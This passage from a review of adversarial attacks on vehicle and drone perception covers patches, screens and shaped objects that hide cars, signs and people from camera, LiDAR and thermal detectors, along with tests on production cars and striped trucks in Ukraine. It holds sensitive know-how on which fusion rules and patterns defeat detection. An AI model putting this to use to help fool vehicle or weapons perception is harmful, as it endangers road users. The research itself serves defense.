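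Tarchoun and colleagues suggest using detectors that combine all the views before deciding where people are. Their group later attacked such a detector digitally, according to Răduţoiu and colleagues. A patch computed on a single-view detector did poorly, and the attack weakened as fewer views were attacked. Both studies used flat patches. Clothing patterned all over would be a harder test for these detectors, since in simulation it worked almost equally well from all sides against single cameras.

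### Screens that follow the viewer

A printed pattern has to be a compromise between views, but a screen can show a different pattern for each.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues used a parked car to test patches that change with the camera's position. They attached flat screens to the car's back and left side, computed patches for different ranges of angles, and filmed from 4 meters away while moving around the car. They switched the patches by hand instead of using a sensor to locate the camera. Over a quarter circle, YOLO v2 failed to report a car in up to 80% of frames, though it may have labeled the car as a bus or truck in some of them. With patches designed to prevent those labels too, the best rate was 72%.

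Most of the improvement came from adding a second screen rather than from switching patches. With unchanging patches, the best success rate in views around the back of the car was 43% with one screen and 74% with two. Switching between two sets of patches raised it to 81%, but three sets lowered it to 64% and four to 52%. In principle, more sets should never lower the rate, because the screens could keep showing the same one. The rate probably fell because the team had only 471 training frames, so adding sets left fewer frames for computing each patch.

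The screens also worked poorly outside the conditions they were designed for. Their success rate was at most 23% in bright sun and at most 14% against YOLO v3, and the attack did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN.

The problem is more basic when several cameras watch at once. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, notes that the screens at different places on the car could handle several cameras. That works if each camera sees a different screen. If two cameras see the same screen from different angles, the attacker again needs one pattern that works for both. Alternating quickly between two patches would show each camera the wrong one about half the time. The attacker also has to know where every camera is, which is unlikely on a busy road.

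### Choosing where to look next

A system that controls its camera can move it to get a better view. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a system, called EAD. One network combines each new image with a stored summary of the earlier ones, called the belief, and makes a prediction. A second network, the policy, uses the belief to choose the camera's next movement. By default, EAD takes four steps.

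Wu and colleagues show that an ideally trained policy would choose the view that most reduces uncertainty about the answer *y*, measured as

H(*y* | *b*) − H(*y* | *b*, *o*),

where *b* is the current belief, *o* the new image and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the system gives equal chances to "car" and "no car", an uncertainty of 1 bit. If one view would leave it 90% sure, its uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits. A view that would leave it 60% sure would reduce uncertainty only to 0.97 bits, so the policy should choose the first view. In practice, the policy does not calculate these values for each possible view. It learns useful movements during training, from whether they improve the predictions.

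Tests on face recognition measured the benefit of random camera movement separately from that of a learned movement policy. The attacker used a patch to make the system mistake one person for another. Random movement alone cut a simple patch's success rate from 100% to about 4%, but a patch designed to work across viewing angles still succeeded 77% of the time. Using the belief to combine the images reduced this to 31%, and adding the learned policy reduced it to 11%. Training on random-noise patches brought it down to 7%.

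Wu and colleagues tested object detection in 360 CARLA scenes where a patch on a billboard hid a vehicle from the detector. The patches lowered Mask R-CNN's mean AP across object classes from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%. EAD raised it to about 39.4%, recovering roughly half of the loss. Moving the camera shifted the billboard patch relative to the vehicle in the image, whereas a pattern on the vehicle itself would move with the vehicle.

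Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found that EAD often returned to views it had already tried, because it considered only the next step. Their successor, REIN-EAD, plans over up to 16 steps. It learns by trial and error, with a reward after each step of

*r* = L(previous prediction) − γ · L(new prediction),

where L is the error and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later results count. With γ = 1, a movement that lowers the error from 2.0 to 1.2 earns a reward of 0.8. This method doesn't require a differentiable simulator, so developers could in principle train it with real equipment.

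Yang and colleagues tested 41 vehicles in CARLA, with patterns covering a quarter of each vehicle's front view. The next table gives AP averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, which is stricter than the usual score. PatchZero, a filter that finds and removes patches, was trained here on computed attacks. AdvCaT is the pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage.

| Defense | No attack | EOT patch | AdvCaT |
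|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| PatchZero | 80.9% | 76.1% | 40.5% |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Moving the camera helps most clearly against AdvCaT, which the filter mostly failed to remove. Longer planning seems to matter less for detection. In another simulator, REIN-EAD scored 92.1% against the EOT patch and EAD scored 91.6%.

Attackers who know about the moving camera do better. In a test on classifying scanned 3D objects, such an attack succeeded 29% of the time against REIN-EAD, compared with at most 4.3% for the other attacks. Success rates against the other defenses tested were still higher, from 45% to 100%.

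All these results come from simulations in which the camera could move around the object within set limits. A drone could move similarly, but a car must follow the road and may have to brake before it gets a better angle. The vehicle patterns in CARLA also left most of the car uncovered, so a new view could reveal ordinary paint. With camouflage over the whole body, the system would have to find an angle from which the pattern fails, and BEVCA's uneven results suggest that such angles often exist.

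## Cameras combined with LiDAR, radar and thermal sensors

A second camera records the same paint from another angle, so a pattern that covers the whole object may fool it too. LiDAR, radar and thermal sensors measure properties that paint hardly changes. How much these sensors protect a car depends on how its software combines the readings.

### What paint leaves unchanged

A camera records reflected visible light, so an attacker only has to change an object's colors. Paint on a car can strengthen or weaken the laser pulses that return to a LiDAR, but the LiDAR points still trace the car's shape. Radar waves a few millimeters long pass through thin layers of ordinary paint or plastic film with little loss, and most of the echo comes from the metal underneath. A thermal camera's image depends mainly on surface temperature. Most inks radiate heat about equally well, so a colorful print looks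 almost uniform in a thermal image, although sunlight may warm its dark areas more than its light ones.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that stickers and posters barely affect a LiDAR point cloud because they change an object's texture but not its shape. LiDAR helps less with road signs, since it can detect a plate on a pole but mostly cannot read what is printed on it, so the car still depends on the camera to read the sign.

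### Where the readings come together

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their lists of objects. It projects each LiDAR box into the camera image and treats it as the same object as a camera box if the two overlap enough. The driving systems Apollo and Autoware.AI fuse their sensors this way, using fixed rules. According to Cao and colleagues, such rules are easier to inspect than a neural network, and engineers can replace one detector without changing the other.

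Early fusion combines the data before detecting anything. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a common version in which the software projects every LiDAR point into the image and attaches the visual features there to the point. One network then detects objects in the enriched point cloud. In another version, a camera detector first finds the objects, and the software passes on only the LiDAR points in their direction.

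In feature-level fusion, separate networks extract features from the images and the point cloud, and another network merges these features, often on a bird's-eye-view map like those in camera-only models. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most recent models use this design because it performs best.

### The rule decides how much fusion protects

Suppose a pattern makes the camera detector miss a car in 70% of frames, while the LiDAR detector misses it in 2%, and the misses are independent. If the software accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses the car only when both detectors do:

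0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses the car whenever either detector does:

1 − (0.3 × 0.98) = 0.706, or 70.6%.

The second rule misses the car 50 times as often as the first, with the same sensors and the same pattern. The assumption of independence matters little here. However the misses are related, the first rule misses the car at most 2% of the time, because a LiDAR detection is enough, and the second misses it at least 70% of the time.

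Accepting a detection from either sensor produces more false alarms than requiring both to agree. If the camera detector reports a nonexistent object in 2% of frames and the LiDAR detector does so in 1%, again independently, accepting either gives a false alarm in 2.98% of frames and requiring both gives one in 0.02%. At 20 frames per second, the first rule gives a false alarm every 1.7 seconds and the second gives one about every four minutes. A tracker would filter out most of the brief false alarms, but not a printed picture of a pedestrian that fools the camera detector in every frame. As with several cameras, accepting either sensor protects against hiding attacks but exposes the car to appearing attacks.

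Many systems use something between the two rules, such as a weighted average. With a camera score of 0.1 and a LiDAR score of 0.9, equal weights give 0.5, while a weight of 0.8 on LiDAR gives 0.74. In their survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang and colleagues treat fusion as passing on an error only if the attacked sensor dominates the result. Software can also raise an alarm when the sensors disagree, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it then needs a way to select which sensor to use.

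The 2% miss rate assumed for LiDAR is also optimistic at long range, where few laser points land on an object. If the LiDAR detector misses a distant car 40% of the time, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor still misses the car 28% of the time.

A system can in effect require its sensors to agree, even without an explicit rule. In the version of early fusion where the camera detector chooses which LiDAR points to pass on, a car that the camera misses never reaches the next stage. The miss rate is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.02), which is again 70.6%.

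### How one sensor can mislead a learned model

A model that learns to fuse features has no explicit rule for resolving disagreements. Cheng and colleagues explain the resulting weakness with a small network in which each fused feature is a weighted sum of image and LiDAR features. If an attack changes one image feature by Δ, the fused feature *c* becomes

*c*′ = *c* + *w*Δ,

where *w* is the weight that the network gives to that image feature. Every fused feature with a nonzero weight changes, even though the LiDAR data are untouched.

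Suppose a model computes its evidence for a car as 0.4 times the camera feature plus 0.6 times the LiDAR feature, and reports a car when the evidence exceeds 0.3. Normally both features are 1, so the evidence is 1. If the camera fails and its feature drops to 0, the evidence is 0.6 and the model still reports the car. But if a pattern pushes the camera feature to −1, the evidence falls to 0.2 and the model misses the car. A model that works with a broken camera can therefore still fail when a pattern alters the camera feature. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because sensor readings rarely conflict so strongly in the training data.

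In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by placing a simulated object on the roofs of other vehicles. They optimized the object's shape and colors to attack MMF, a detector that projects image features into three dimensions and merges them with LiDAR features. A single object had to work on every vehicle in a dataset. To attack through one sensor, they optimized the object only for its effect on that sensor's part of the network, though both sensors still registered it. They used KITTI, an older public driving dataset, and XENITH, a larger one recorded in North American cities.

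| Detector | Object computed to mislead | Vehicles hidden, KITTI | Vehicles hidden, XENITH | Trials with a new false object, XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% | 10.7% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Neither (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 26.1% | 42.8% | 10.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 32.8% | 43.2% | 11.8% |

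Adding a camera made attacks through LiDAR much weaker, but it also let the attacker target the camera images, which worked better. Tu and colleagues conclude that image inputs make a detector more vulnerable. Their results clearly support this on XENITH, where the best attack hid 43.2% of vehicles from the fused detector and 23.8% from the LiDAR-only one, but on KITTI the two rates were almost equal. The measure also favors the attacker, because a vehicle counts as hidden unless the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than 70%. A car 4.8 meters long would count as hidden if the predicted box were the right size but shifted lengthwise by about 85 centimeters.

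The object also caused false detections far behind the vehicle that carried it. Two things many meters apart can appear next to each other in an image, so a projection error of a few pixels attaches the object's image features to distant LiDAR points. Such errors are common because the LiDAR takes time to complete each sweep, while the camera captures its image in an instant.

### Flat patches against six fusion models

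Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-LiDAR models using only flat patches, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. They had full access to each model. For comparison, they also attacked BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. They first searched automatically for the parts of the image where changes did the most damage. In four of the fusion models, these were the objects themselves. In the other two, both called BEVFusion, changes anywhere in the scene, even on empty road, could affect the result.

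The team therefore tried two kinds of patch in nuScenes recordings. One was a 1-meter square on the back of a car driving ahead. The other measured 2 by 2.5 meters and lay on the road 7 meters in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. The table gives the average detection score of the car ahead and, for the road patch, the AP averaged over seven kinds of object.

| Model | Car ahead: no patch | Patch on the car | All objects: no patch | Patch on the road |
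|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

With the patch on the car, every model's average score fell below 0.3, the threshold for reporting an object. The fusion models lost 79% of their score on average and the camera-only model lost 90%, so the LiDAR data gave little protection. A LiDAR-only model would have been unaffected, because the patch was not in its data. Cameras also add relatively little accuracy in normal conditions. On the full nuScenes benchmark, adding cameras to LiDAR raised BEVFusion-PKU's AP from 0.649 to 0.679.

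Cheng and colleagues computed the car patch using the first half of a recording and tested it on the second half, which made the test easier because the target car and the drive were the same. In simulation, the patch's effect depended on its size and distance, as with patches against camera-only detectors. DeepInteraction gave a car with a half-meter patch an average score of 0.19 at 8 meters, 0.40 at 10 meters and 0.63 at 15 meters, compared with 0.66 for the unpatched car. A 1-meter patch still held the score to 0.15 at 15 meters. The effect of the road patch dropped abruptly with distance. A larger version, 3 by 5 meters, cut BEVFusion-PKU's AP by 59% at 9 meters but by less than 1% at 10 meters.

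For the physical test, the team laid a printed patch on a closed road and photographed three people near it with a phone. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs. BEVFusion-PKU's average score for the people was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. But the LiDAR data came from the original nuScenes recording, in which other people had stood in about the same places. The test shows that the patch still worked after it was printed and photographed, but a camera and LiDAR never recorded the scene together.

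Adding radar does not seem to solve the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs with eight kinds of change to the camera images and three to the radar data. Even moderate changes to the images severely reduced the accuracy of both object detection and distance estimates. The radar changes did less damage, especially to object detection. The study recommends that fusion models estimate each sensor's reliability at any given moment instead of treating all sensors as equally reliable.

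### Training against attacks through the camera

Tu and colleagues retrained their detector while a program kept updating the rooftop object to fool it. On XENITH, this cut the share of trials in which the object hid a vehicle or created a false one from 49.8% to 15.0%. They then added layers that smooth out unusual patterns in the image features, and the rate fell to 10.8%. A random object had caused an error in 9.2% of trials with the original detector, so the attack kept little of its advantage over a random object. AP on unaltered data dropped only from 84.6% to 84.0%. Compressing the images, a defense that needs less computation, had almost no effect.

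The retraining worked better against hidden vehicles than against false objects. The share of trials with a hidden vehicle fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share with a new false object fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining false objects partly to the faulty match between pixels and LiDAR points, which retraining does not correct. They also warn that the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack.

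Cheng and colleagues found that a model's image network affects where a patch works. The two models that were vulnerable to a patch on the road processed images with a transformer, which may let a patch affect distant objects. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network instead, the sensitive areas shrank toward the objects. This change should help against a patch on the road but not one on the car itself, since the models with convolutional networks were just as vulnerable to patches on the car.

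### Objects that affect several sensors

If a late-fusion system accepts a detection from either sensor, an attacker has to fool both. A printed pattern cannot do this, so researchers have turned to objects with altered shapes or materials. The attacker has to build the whole object rather than apply the method to an existing car or sign.

Cao and colleagues computed shapes for a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. Changing an object's shape moves its LiDAR points and changes its shading in the camera image. As with camouflage, computing the shapes requires gradients, so the team wrote differentiable approximations of the camera image and the LiDAR processing. They had full access to the detectors used in Apollo and Autoware.AI, and counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and the LiDAR detector missed the object. Such an attack works regardless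 of how the software combines the two results.

The objects were inserted digitally into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 meters ahead of the car. Both detectors missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of detectors. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the particular shape mattered. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. This is a stronger result than a per-frame success rate because it includes tracking and braking, though only on one simulated single-lane road.

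The evidence from real sensors is more limited. Early in the project, Cao and colleagues drove a car with a LiDAR around a 3D-printed cube. An older Apollo detector missed this cube in 107 of 108 frames but found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. They did not test with a camera, and they later lost access to the car. They then placed a small printed cone on a paper road in the laboratory and recorded it with a phone camera and a real LiDAR. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found a normal cone at 19. At full scale, all these positions would be about 3 to 3.5 meters from the sensors, much too close to test a normal approach. The team did not include radar, and avoided car-sized objects because they are hard to print.

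In 2024 Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to radar. They showed that objects designed to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time could get past the checks between sensors, according to *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). These objects rely on reflective materials as well as patterns and shape. The attacker had full access to the target system.

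*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) needs much less access. Its program uses only the final boxes and confidence scores of two detectors, YOLO v10 for camera and MambaFusion for camera and LiDAR combined. A language model repeatedly edits the description of a human figure, and an image-based generator turns the description into a 3D object. The program inserts the object digitally into nuScenes scenes, 5 to 15 meters ahead of the car, and keeps an edit if the figure becomes harder to detect but still looks enough like a pedestrian. The table gives the share of trials in which each detector missed the figure.

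| Figure | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimized | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Optimized against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Optimized against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Optimized against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

The figure optimized against the camera detector had almost no effect on the fusion detector, which missed it in 23% of trials, compared with 20% for the ordinary figure. Attacks through the camera worked much better for Tu and for Cheng, but both teams computed them using the fusion model itself. An attacker without access to that model may find a fused system considerably harder to fool than those results suggest.

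The last row again shows how much the rule matters. One detector missed the object in 68% of trials, the other in 96%, and both in 64%, so at least one missed it in every trial (68 + 96 − 64 = 100). A car that required both detectors to agree would never have reacted, while one that accepted either would have failed to react in 64% of trials.

Nobody built any of these figures. The program optimized a new one for each of 50 frames from 10 scenes, with up to 800 queries to the detectors per frame, whereas a real object would have to work in every frame it appears in. The attack also hides the generated figure, not a real person. The paper's comparison with earlier methods is unreliable because it lists the attack by Cao and colleagues with a success rate of 18.6% against the camera detector and 20.9% against both detectors at once. This is impossible, since any attack that fools both detectors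 also fools the camera detector.

Attackers can also send false laser or radio signals into the sensors, but these signals are not patterns on an object.

### Patches for visible and thermal cameras

Surveillance systems and some vehicles pair an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which can detect people in the dark by their body heat. A printed shirt soon takes on nearly the same temperature all over, so its pattern largely disappears from the thermal image. To fool both cameras, an attacker has to change the shirt's material as well as its colors, to control the heat that reaches the thermal camera.

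A thermal camera records almost nothing of a patch's colors and an ordinary camera doesn't record its temperature, but both record its outline if it differs from its surroundings in color and temperature. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei et al., 2023) therefore optimizes the shape of the patch instead of the picture on it. The same shape has to lower the scores of two detectors, so the attacker has to compromise between them, much as a pattern that has to work from several angles is a compromise between those angles.

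*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists a later physical attack on object detectors by Zhu and colleagues (2026). Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on LLVIP and FLIR, two datasets that include thermal images. It also assumes full access to the detectors.

Temperature is also harder to control than color. A patch worn against the body gradually warms up, and the contrast between a person and the background changes with the weather, so a shape that works on a cold night may work less well on a warm one. But a thermal detector also has less contrast to use when the background is nearly as warm as the person.

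### How few tests involve real fused systems

Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven cover attacks on systems that fuse sensors. Two of these involve GPS, which a car uses to find its own position, and the other five mainly concern object detection. The five include the studies by Tu et al., Cheng et al. and Cao et al., and the 2024 study by Zhu et al.

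Only 15 of the 48 studies include any real-world tests, and even fewer cover varied weather and light. Among the fusion studies, Tu and colleagues used only simulated objects, Cheng and colleagues combined new photographs with old LiDAR data, and Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only on a miniature road. None of the three teams drove a vehicle with a working camera and LiDAR toward an attack.

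Defenses have had even less testing. According to the review, 16 of the studies propose multi-sensor defenses. Researchers often show that an attack works on one sensor and then recommend fusion as the remedy, without testing whether a particular fusion method would stop it. That recommendation is incomplete, because Tu and Cheng fooled detectors that already fused camera and LiDAR data.

Khan, Islam and Hasan blame the shortage of tests mainly on cost and access. Real-world multi-sensor tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented cars, and common simulators do not model multi-sensor attacks realistically. Manufacturers rarely disclose how their cars combine sensor readings, so academic researchers mostly test open-source systems and published models, which may combine them differently from cars on the road.

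## Tests on commercial cars and use in the field

Manufacturers keep their detection software closed, but anyone can test it by driving a rented car past a patterned sign and watching the dashboard. Wang and colleagues did this with four production cars and presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. Two earlier papers had each tested only one commercial car, a Tesla in one and an unnamed model in the other, and had tried each attack once.

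### Thirty combinations on a parking roof

The team chose hiding attacks that had already worked with printed signs on detectors other than the one they were computed for, since these had the best chance against a closed system. Three attacks qualified: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (RP2), the attack of Zhao and colleagues, and FTE. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from their inventors. On the original detectors, the rebuilt attack of Zhao and colleagues succeeded in 84.5% of frames, compared with 60.5% in their paper. FTE matched its published 98.8% almost exactly, and RP2 came within three percentage points of its published rate. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the cars.

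Wang and colleagues computed each of the three attacks on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They tested four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not disclose which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both. This gives five pairs of car and sign and, with three attacks and two surrogates for each pair, 30 combinations.

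The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each drive began about 50 meters from the sign, too far for any of the cars to detect a clean one, and continued at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. The team drove each combination three times. With clean signs, every car displayed the right symbol in all three drives.

The dashboards did not show live detections. A new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, where the limit begins to apply. The team therefore scored each approach as a whole and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The table shows how many of the three drives had a successful attack.

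| Attack | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

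Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on detectors other than the one used to compute the pattern.

However, those two averages measure different things. The 51.6% average includes RP2's 18.9%, for example, which is the share of outdoor frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign. A success rate for whole approaches would usually be lower, even with the same detector. Using SysHA, their formula for whole approaches, Wang and colleagues estimated an average success rate of 12.6% for stop-sign attacks on six academic detectors, compared with 39.1% per frame. On the cars, stop-sign attacks worked in 2 of 12 combinations, or 16.7%. Twelve combinations are too few for a close comparison, and the formula assumed higher speeds, but the cars' stop-sign recognition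 does not look clearly harder to fool than the academic detectors. The cars' overall rate is only 6.67% because the attacks failed in all 18 speed-limit combinations.

The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the best record, with 89.8% on other detectors and a success on the unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the worst record but fooled Car 2 every time, though only when computed on Faster R-CNN. The attack of Zhao and colleagues also fooled Car 2, but only when computed on YOLO v5. An attacker could not have predicted these results, but could have discovered them by renting the same model of car and trying all six stop signs. The full set of tests took the team a little over two hours per car. An attacker interested in one model of car needs only one available pattern that fools it, and two patterns fooled Car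 2's stop-sign recognition.

### What the cars remember

To find out why so many attacks had failed, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars kept signs in memory after the signs were gone. They parked each car, displayed a clean sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. If the car had stored a speed limit, the limit would appear on the dashboard at that spot. If it had stored a stop sign, the symbol would stay on until the car passed the spot and then disappear.

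Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every trial, even when it had been visible for one second and gone for a minute. Car 1 never retained it, even after the shortest wait. A tracker typically keeps an unseen object for no more than about 3 seconds, so the three cars must have been storing the sign with its location, which is how spatial memory was discovered in commercial cars.

Some memory for speed limits was to be expected, because a car that displays the limit only once it is beside the sign has to store the limit for at least the last few meters, when the sign is out of the front camera's view. The experiment showed that the memory lasts much longer and depends on location rather than time. The evidence is weaker for stop signs, which most of the attack papers target, because only two of the cars recognized them and only one of those had the memory.

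Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, since a car that remembers an object needs to detect it only once to defeat a hiding attack. But memory cannot be the whole reason, because Car 1 had no spatial memory and still resisted all six stop-sign attacks. Both successes were against Car 2, which did have it. If memory were the main obstacle, Car 2 should have been harder to attack than Car 1.

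The scoring may explain part of this. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so even a brief display on Car 1 would apparently have counted as a failed attack. In that case, Car 1 got some of the benefit of having a memory under this scoring, even though it had none.

Car 2's failures are harder to reconcile with the memory explanation. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, or nearly 450 frames at 20 frames per second. Car 2 could memorize a sign it had seen for one second, so the two patterns must have kept working for most of that time. Its detector probably failed to recognize them at almost any distance. The other cars may have recognized every patterned sign throughout the approach, in which case the attacks failed because they did not transfer. Memory would have made the difference only where a pattern worked at some distances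 and not at others, and the dashboard doesn't show how often that happened. Parking each car at several distances from a patterned stop sign and uncovering the sign for a second would help show whether the attacks failed because of memory or because they did not transfer.

The team had put the signs up temporarily on a roof, so the cars could not have taken them from a map. Wang and colleagues can only speculate about why Car 2 was so easy to fool. The manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or the car may use an older network because new designs take years to reach production.

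### What the slow drives leave open

According to the team's formula, a sign is harder to hide from a slow car. If a car needs one second to memorize a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so during a 50-meter approach at 5 mph, but only four or five at 25 mph. A pattern with an independent 90% probability of defeating each chance would hide the sign in 9% of the slow approaches and 62% of the faster ones. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at ordinary speeds, while the two patterns that worked did so at the slower, harder speed.

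Wang and colleagues tested each combination in only three drives. They explain that 30 drives per combination would have taken at least 10 hours per car, during which the light would have changed. An attack that works on half of all approaches would fail in all three drives 12.5% of the time. But it would give mixed results 75% of the time, and an attack that works on a fifth of approaches would do so almost half the time. None of the 30 combinations gave mixed results, so most of them probably work either nearly always or almost never, at least in bright afternoon sun.

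They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is hard to justify, because the estimate counts every car sold by the five brands and assumes that the system in one model, such as the Camry, is representative of the whole brand.

The study also tested only hiding attacks, so how these four cars would respond to a fake sign is unknown. The tests did not involve braking either. An attack counted as successful if a symbol was missing from the dashboard. A driver looking at the road would still have seen a stop sign with stickers on it.

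### Striped trucks in Ukraine

People also try to use patterns against detectors outside the laboratory. According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the outlet Defense Express reported on a Russian KamAZ truck painted in black and white on May 30, 2026. More pictures appeared on social media within days. Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two designs on heavy KamAZ and Ural trucks, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaflike swirls. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tires, which computed camouflage usually leaves bare.

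The style is known as dazzle camouflage, after the angular patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in the First World War. The patterns left a ship visible but made it harder for a submarine crew to judge its speed and heading before firing a torpedo.

The stripes on the trucks are presumably meant to counter drones. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, cites a Russian military blogger who called them an attempt to confuse the guidance of the Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes far behind the front. It also quotes James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, who said the purpose was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". In the same article, a Russian blogger doubts that the paint will affect modern drones and writes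 that only combat will show whether it does.

So far, the public evidence consists of photographs and expert opinion. No one has published how often a drone's software misses striped trucks compared with plain ones, or whether striped trucks survive longer.

The effect of a missed detection would also depend on what the software does. *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology platform, said a human always authorizes a strike. The Hornet's software can propose targets, which an operator then confirms or adjusts, and one operator can supervise several drones. Paint that stops the software from proposing a truck could save the truck if the operator is busy with other drones. But if the operator is watching the video, a zebra-striped truck on a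 dirt road is very easy to see. Once the operator has selected it, the software may only have to follow that part of the image, and bold stripes could make that easier.

The paint may also offer little protection against thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organization Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint would offer very little protection if they rely mainly on the thermal image. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, added that much depends on how the drone combines the two and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

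### Unfamiliar paint and optimized patterns

Researchers made nearly all the patterns they have tested by optimizing them against a detector, but nothing published suggests that anyone did this for the trucks' stripes. The stripes rely instead on making the trucks look unlike the images from which the detector learned. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin described this effect to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as pushing the vehicles "out of distribution".

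Unfamiliar patterns have usually done little to fool detectors in controlled tests. Random noise and random camouflage, for example, hid few people from YOLO detectors. But those detectors had trained on pictures of people in all kinds of clothes, and a detector of military trucks may have trained on much less varied pictures. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy pointed out, according to Euromaidan Press, that Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings, so models learn to look for those too. If a model relies heavily on green paint, almost any other paint could make it less accurate.

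Russia may also have made its bombers harder for object detectors to recognize by laying car tires across their wings. Satellite images showed the tires on parked bombers in 2023. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on top, but she did not give a miss rate.

An attacker needs neither the drone's model nor a surrogate to use an unoptimized pattern. Several models trained on similar pictures of green trucks might all do worse on a striped one, whereas an optimized pattern may work on one detector and fail on another. However, nobody has checked beforehand whether the unoptimized pattern works on any of these models.

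### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

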